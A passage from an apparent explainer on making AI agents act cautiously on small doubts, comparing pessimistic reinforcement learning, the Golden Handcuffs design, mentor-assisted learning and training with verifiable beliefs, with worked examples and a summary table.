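With β at 0.95, the robot ignores the full tank and would risk any loss. With β at 0.9995, it treats the full tank as certain and refuses even the last bet, which has an expected value of about +0.999. This kind of pessimism therefore does not solve the prodigality problem for doubts too small to reach the list, and it makes the agent too cautious about the doubts that do reach it.

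The agent can still learn to do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, but heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of asking the mentor shrinks to 0. But the calculation is practical only for very simple sets of models, and in the Hear This Idea interview Cohen said he was finding pessimistic reinforcement learning "tricky" in practice.

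More practical versions use approximations. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) describes a way to choose policies that are pessimistic where a learned world model is uncertain. The paper reports better safety and performance than the leading earlier method on tasks in which the agent sees only images. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives guarantees of high reward even when some mistakes are permanent. The agent does not have to calculate a full set of credences, but it needs a mentor.

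Pessimism can also improve training that keeps an agent close to human behaviour. This training often penalises actions that a learned imitation of people would be unlikely to take. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitation may be unsure what a person would do and give a harmful action some probability, so the penalty for that action is small. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a pessimistic imitation and summarises the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". If the rule leaves the agent without an acceptable action, the agent should ask for help.

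### Making new actions look dangerous

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious while letting it maximise expected reward most of the time. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and may have a lot to lose.

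Suppose the agent's usual behaviour earns 0.9 at each step. A new plan promises 1, but the agent has a doubt d that it will lead to −L instead. It prefers the new plan only if

(1 − d) − dL > 0.9,

or d < 0.1/(1 + L). If L is 99, the agent rejects the plan unless its doubt is below one in a thousand. This is the break-even doubt of a lopsided bet, and the designers have used an imaginary loss to lower it. The method has no effect on an agent that is certain the plan is safe.

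The necessary doubt comes from credences that favour simple models. If a short computer program could distinguish a new event from everything that has happened before, a model in which that event leads to −L is also fairly simple, and the agent's experience has not contradicted it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does not, by itself, cause a sufficiently simple event for the first time. If its best plan has an expected reward of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor. The mentor only needs to know a safe action and does not have to recognise every catastrophe.

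This protection can fail against harms that take a long program to describe. Under credences of this kind, each extra bit of program length roughly halves a model's probability. Doubling L halves the break-even doubt, which extends the protection to events only about one bit more complicated. Doubling a large L also roughly quadruples several terms in Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on how far the agent can fall short of its best mentor.

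The mentor may also be busy for a long time. To learn what the mentors know, the agent starts following one at random moments. These moments become rarer, but the periods of following gradually become longer. On the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, an agent that discounts future rewards by 1% per step would spend about 70% of its time following mentors around step one million, about 26% around step one billion and about 4% around step one trillion. A practical agent might use another schedule, but the ideal agent in the proof cannot be computed exactly.

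### Training agents to act on their doubts

Sin and colleagues tried to train their three models not to guess while several answers were still possible. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, uses each training task's simulator to calculate the exact probability of every answer given what the agent has seen.

In the cups task, once only cups 2 and 4 are left, rewarding correct answers would sometimes reward a guess. Rewarding true statements would not encourage honest doubt either. If a judge scores the agent by the share of its listed possibilities that are correct, "cup 2 or cup 4" scores 1/2, while "cup 4" scores 1 or 0 and also averages 1/2. Sin and colleagues make this criticism of Agent-BRACE, a 2026 method in which an agent attaches certainty words to its claims and a judge compares them with the truth.

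Their own method calculates what an ideal player would do with the same evidence and rewards the agent for doing the same. Lifting another cup gets a score of about 0, while answering "cup 4" gets −7.42 whether or not the guess is right. The calculation also uses the agent's measured accuracy, so an agent that often misreads the evidence has to gather more before it answers.

Training raised accuracy for all three models on all three sets of tasks, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B, averaged over three test runs. Only the hidden-object games resembled its training tasks.

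| Training | Hidden-object games | Visual puzzles | Simulated kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the model states its belief | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Reward for stating the right belief | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Reward for taking the right action | 36.2% | 28.7% | 61.2% |

Rewarding agents for actions that fitted the evidence helped, but rewarding them for stating their beliefs accurately did not. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agents had listed several possible answers, the three models gave a final answer 0.1% to 2.2% of the time after training on actions, compared with 3% to 68% before. They improved mainly by waiting for more evidence. Their stated beliefs were not consistently more accurate, and given the same amount of evidence, they were no more likely to be right than the untrained models. On the visual puzzles, they still gave 84% to 90% of their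 answers before the best answer had a probability of 0.95.

The method also took less computing time than training with a language model as the judge, about 74 GPU hours for one model compared with 120. But it needs training tasks in which a simulator can list every possible hidden state. The observations in these tasks are always correct, so the agent never learns to doubt the evidence. Designers could add faulty sensors to the simulator and calculate the probabilities in the same way.

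The results also don't show what the agent would do with a lopsided bet. In every task, a correct answer earned a reward that shrank slightly with time, and a wrong one earned nothing. An agent trained on these payoffs might learn to wait for a fixed amount of evidence, even when a mistake would lose 10,000. Wang and colleagues found that language models hardly change their decisions as the penalty grows, which makes this a serious possibility. Training would need to vary the size of the loss and reward the agent for adjusting how much evidence it waits for.

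How a designer scores credences also affects whether an agent keeps small doubts. Suppose the tank is empty 99.9% of the time when the gauge reads "empty". If training penalises the square of the error, reporting 1 instead of 0.999 raises the average penalty by only one millionth, so training does almost nothing to preserve the doubt that would stop the robot from taking the shortcut. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for being certain of something false. But even with that score, reporting 0.99999 instead of 0.999 raises the average penalty by only about 0.004, and the robot would then accept the shortcut. Good average calibration therefore does not guarantee good decisions about rare, large losses. Sin and colleagues used a logarithmic score in one version of their method, but limited the penalty and gave it little weight because it would otherwise have encouraged the agent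 to list too many possibilities.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What stays uncertain | Where the numbers come from | What it does with a lopsided bet | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only about signal labels | Every contingent claim about the world | Prior credences about which signals go with which states | Refuses if its doubt is above the break-even point | It omits a sensor fault, or the calculation is too costly |
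| Radical probabilism | Observations and calculations | A process the agent trusts | Refuses if its doubt is above the break-even point, including on logical claims | The trusted process gives badly calibrated weights |
| Averaging noisy rewards | Each individual reward | Past rewards | May accept until it has suffered the loss | It misses constant errors and losses it has not yet met |
| Inverse reward design with worst-case planning | What the designer intended | The stated reward and the conditions in which the designer tested it | Refuses if a sampled reward function includes the loss and refusing is the point of comparison | It avoids good surprises and can miss rare dangers |
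| Acting on the worst plausible model | Which model of the world is true | Credences in models, with a cut-off at β | Refuses if a model on its list predicts a loss, and ignores losses in all other models | It is too cautious about some doubts, ignores others and is costly to run |
| Golden Handcuffs | What new actions will lead to | Credences that favour simple models, and the chosen loss L | Refuses new bets when a simple model predicts disaster | It misses complicated harms and may need a mentor for a long time |
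| Reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs | The hidden answer | Exact probabilities from a simulator during training | Untested, because the payoffs in training did not vary | It may misread evidence or keep the same standard when losses grow |
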